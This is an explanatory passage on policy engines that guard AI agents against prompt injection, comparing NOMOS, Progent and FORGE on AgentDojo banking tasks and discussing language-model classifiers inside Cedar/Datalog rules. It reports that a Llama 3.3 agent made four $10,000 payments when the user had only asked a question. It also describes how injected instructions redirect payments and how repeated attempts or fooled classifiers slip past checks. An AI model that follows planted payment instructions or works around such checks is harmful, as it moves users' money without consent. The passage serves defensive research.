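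NOMOS takes its rules from a company document and applies the same rules to every request. Yu and colleagues compared it with Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The same small model ran the agent in every condition and also wrote Progent's policies.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent, with generated policies | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
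| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

Yu and colleagues built NOMOS, so their comparison isn't independent. They also wrote its banking policy and revised it after seeing how it affected harmless tasks. They couldn't test Progent with handwritten policies because its designers haven't published any. Using a small model may have hurt Progent's results in particular, since Progent needs a good new policy for every task. Yu and colleagues quote much better results that Progent's designers reported on AgentDojo, where generated policies cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and lowered utility by only three points.

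There were only 16 banking tasks, so the difference between the two systems on harmless work could be chance. The difference under attack is larger than chance would explain. But banking suits NOMOS. Its rules blocked most of the legitimate work on Slack, and Yu and colleagues didn't run Progent on Slack.

The individual failures are more informative than the averages. Progent let through 16 attacks, all on requests that didn't give the recipient's account number:

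| User's request | Progent | NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the bill, like last month | Nine attacks succeeded | Refused the attacker's account |
| Pay the bill in a particular file | Three attacks succeeded | Refused the attacker's account, but also the real payee's |
| Refund someone, with the details in past transactions | Four attacks succeeded | Refused the attacker's account |

A policy based only on these requests can't specify the right account, so an attacker can supply one. The NOMOS rule allows payments only to people the user has named or paid before, however the request is worded. The rule stops the attacker but also blocks a first payment to a genuine new supplier whose account number is in the bill.

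NOMOS fails in the opposite case, when an attacker asks for a payment to someone the user already knows. In 8 of the 288 attacks, the agent made an unwanted payment to an earlier payee, and the engine allowed it. AgentDojo didn't count these as successful attacks, because the attacker's goal was a different payment. With another model, Llama 3.3, the agent sent four payments of $10,000 to a known payee during a task in which the user had only asked a question. A policy written for that task should have blocked all payments, but nobody tested Progent on it.

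A company could use both kinds of policy and require each action to satisfy both. If *T* is the set of actions the task policy allows and *C* is the set the company policy allows, then

allowed = *T* ∩ *C*

Such a combination could have stopped the $10,000 payments. But it would also block every legitimate action that either policy blocks, so the new supplier would still go unpaid. The best remedy for that is probably to show the user the account number and ask for confirmation, which AgentDojo doesn't allow but a bank's customer service does.

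FORGE has some of Progent's flexibility even though its policy is fixed. Its AgentDojo rules compare each recipient with the current user's request, so the same rule allows different payments for different users. Palumbo and colleagues decided against generating policies during a task because a generated policy isn't guaranteed to match what the user needs.

### Letting a model judge one condition

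Some conditions can't be calculated from records. Palumbo and colleagues give the example of Alex, whose manager wants to know when he is free. They split Alex's personal AI agent, OpenClaw, into four agents with separate memories, including one that handles his private life and one that deals with his manager. The agent that deals with his manager asks the private one about Alex's week, and the first draft of the reply mentions his doctor's appointments, dinner with his parents and stress over a failed sales pitch.

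The policy forbids the private agent from telling other agents why Alex is busy. No list of forbidden words could cover every possible reason, so a second language model reads the draft reply and answers yes or no to whether it gives one. A fixed Datalog rule uses the answer as a predicate and blocks the draft. The agent then rewrites it, seeing only the rejected draft and an explanation of the problem. The new version gives only the times when Alex is busy or free.

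Companies can already buy this arrangement. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that policies could use the company's classifiers, which look for planted instructions and sensitive data, among other things. A classifier usually returns a score, which the policy has to turn into a decision. An example rule in Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* blocks a request if the classifier's confidence that it is violent exceeds 0.2. A lower threshold would catch more violent requests but also refuse more harmless ones, and the right threshold depends on how the classifier performs on the company's own data.

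What the policy still guarantees depends on how the rule uses the answer. Let *F* stand for the fixed conditions and *M* for the model's approval. There are two simple ways to combine them:

narrowing: allow = *F* ∧ *M*

widening: allow = *F* ∨ *M*

When a rule requires both fixed conditions and a model's judgment, an action must satisfy the fixed conditions whatever the model's output. AWS gives the example of a rule that permits a transfer only if the day's total stays below 60,000, a classifier finds no account numbers in the message, and the caller isn't in a blocked group. Even if the classifier is always wrong, this rule never permits a transfer for a blocked caller. An SMT solver could prove this by treating the classifier's output as an unknown that may be true or false.

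The solver could prove only that nothing leaves the bank after the classifier has found an account number, not that no account number ever leaves. With the second formula, anyone who fools the model gets the action approved even if the fixed conditions aren't met. The shop could safely let a model judge whether a complaint deserves a goodwill refund, for example, but only within a fixed limit that the model can't raise.

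Refusals also give an agent chances to try again. If the model misses a leak with probability *f*, and the agent makes *n* independent attempts to send one, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a model misses 5% of leaks, the chance that at least one gets through in ten independent attempts is about 40%. FORGE reduces this risk by not showing the agent Alex's records again when it rewrites a reply, so the rewrite can't add new details. A company could also limit the number of attempts. But an attacker may find wording that gets a leak past the model every time, and Palumbo and colleagues say that measuring such errors under attack remains an open problem.

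A classifier also makes maintenance harder. If its supplier releases a new version, the engine may start making different decisions even though nobody has edited a rule. Change-impact analysis wouldn't detect this, so the company would have to run the new version on recorded requests and compare its answers with the old version's.

A fixed rule avoids these problems where a condition can be recorded as an event. Another of the OpenClaw rules lets a client see unreleased results only after a vice president has approved, and the agent can't get around it by rewording its reply. But the rule detects approval by checking for the word "approved" in the approval tool's result, so a result that read "not approved" would also satisfy it.
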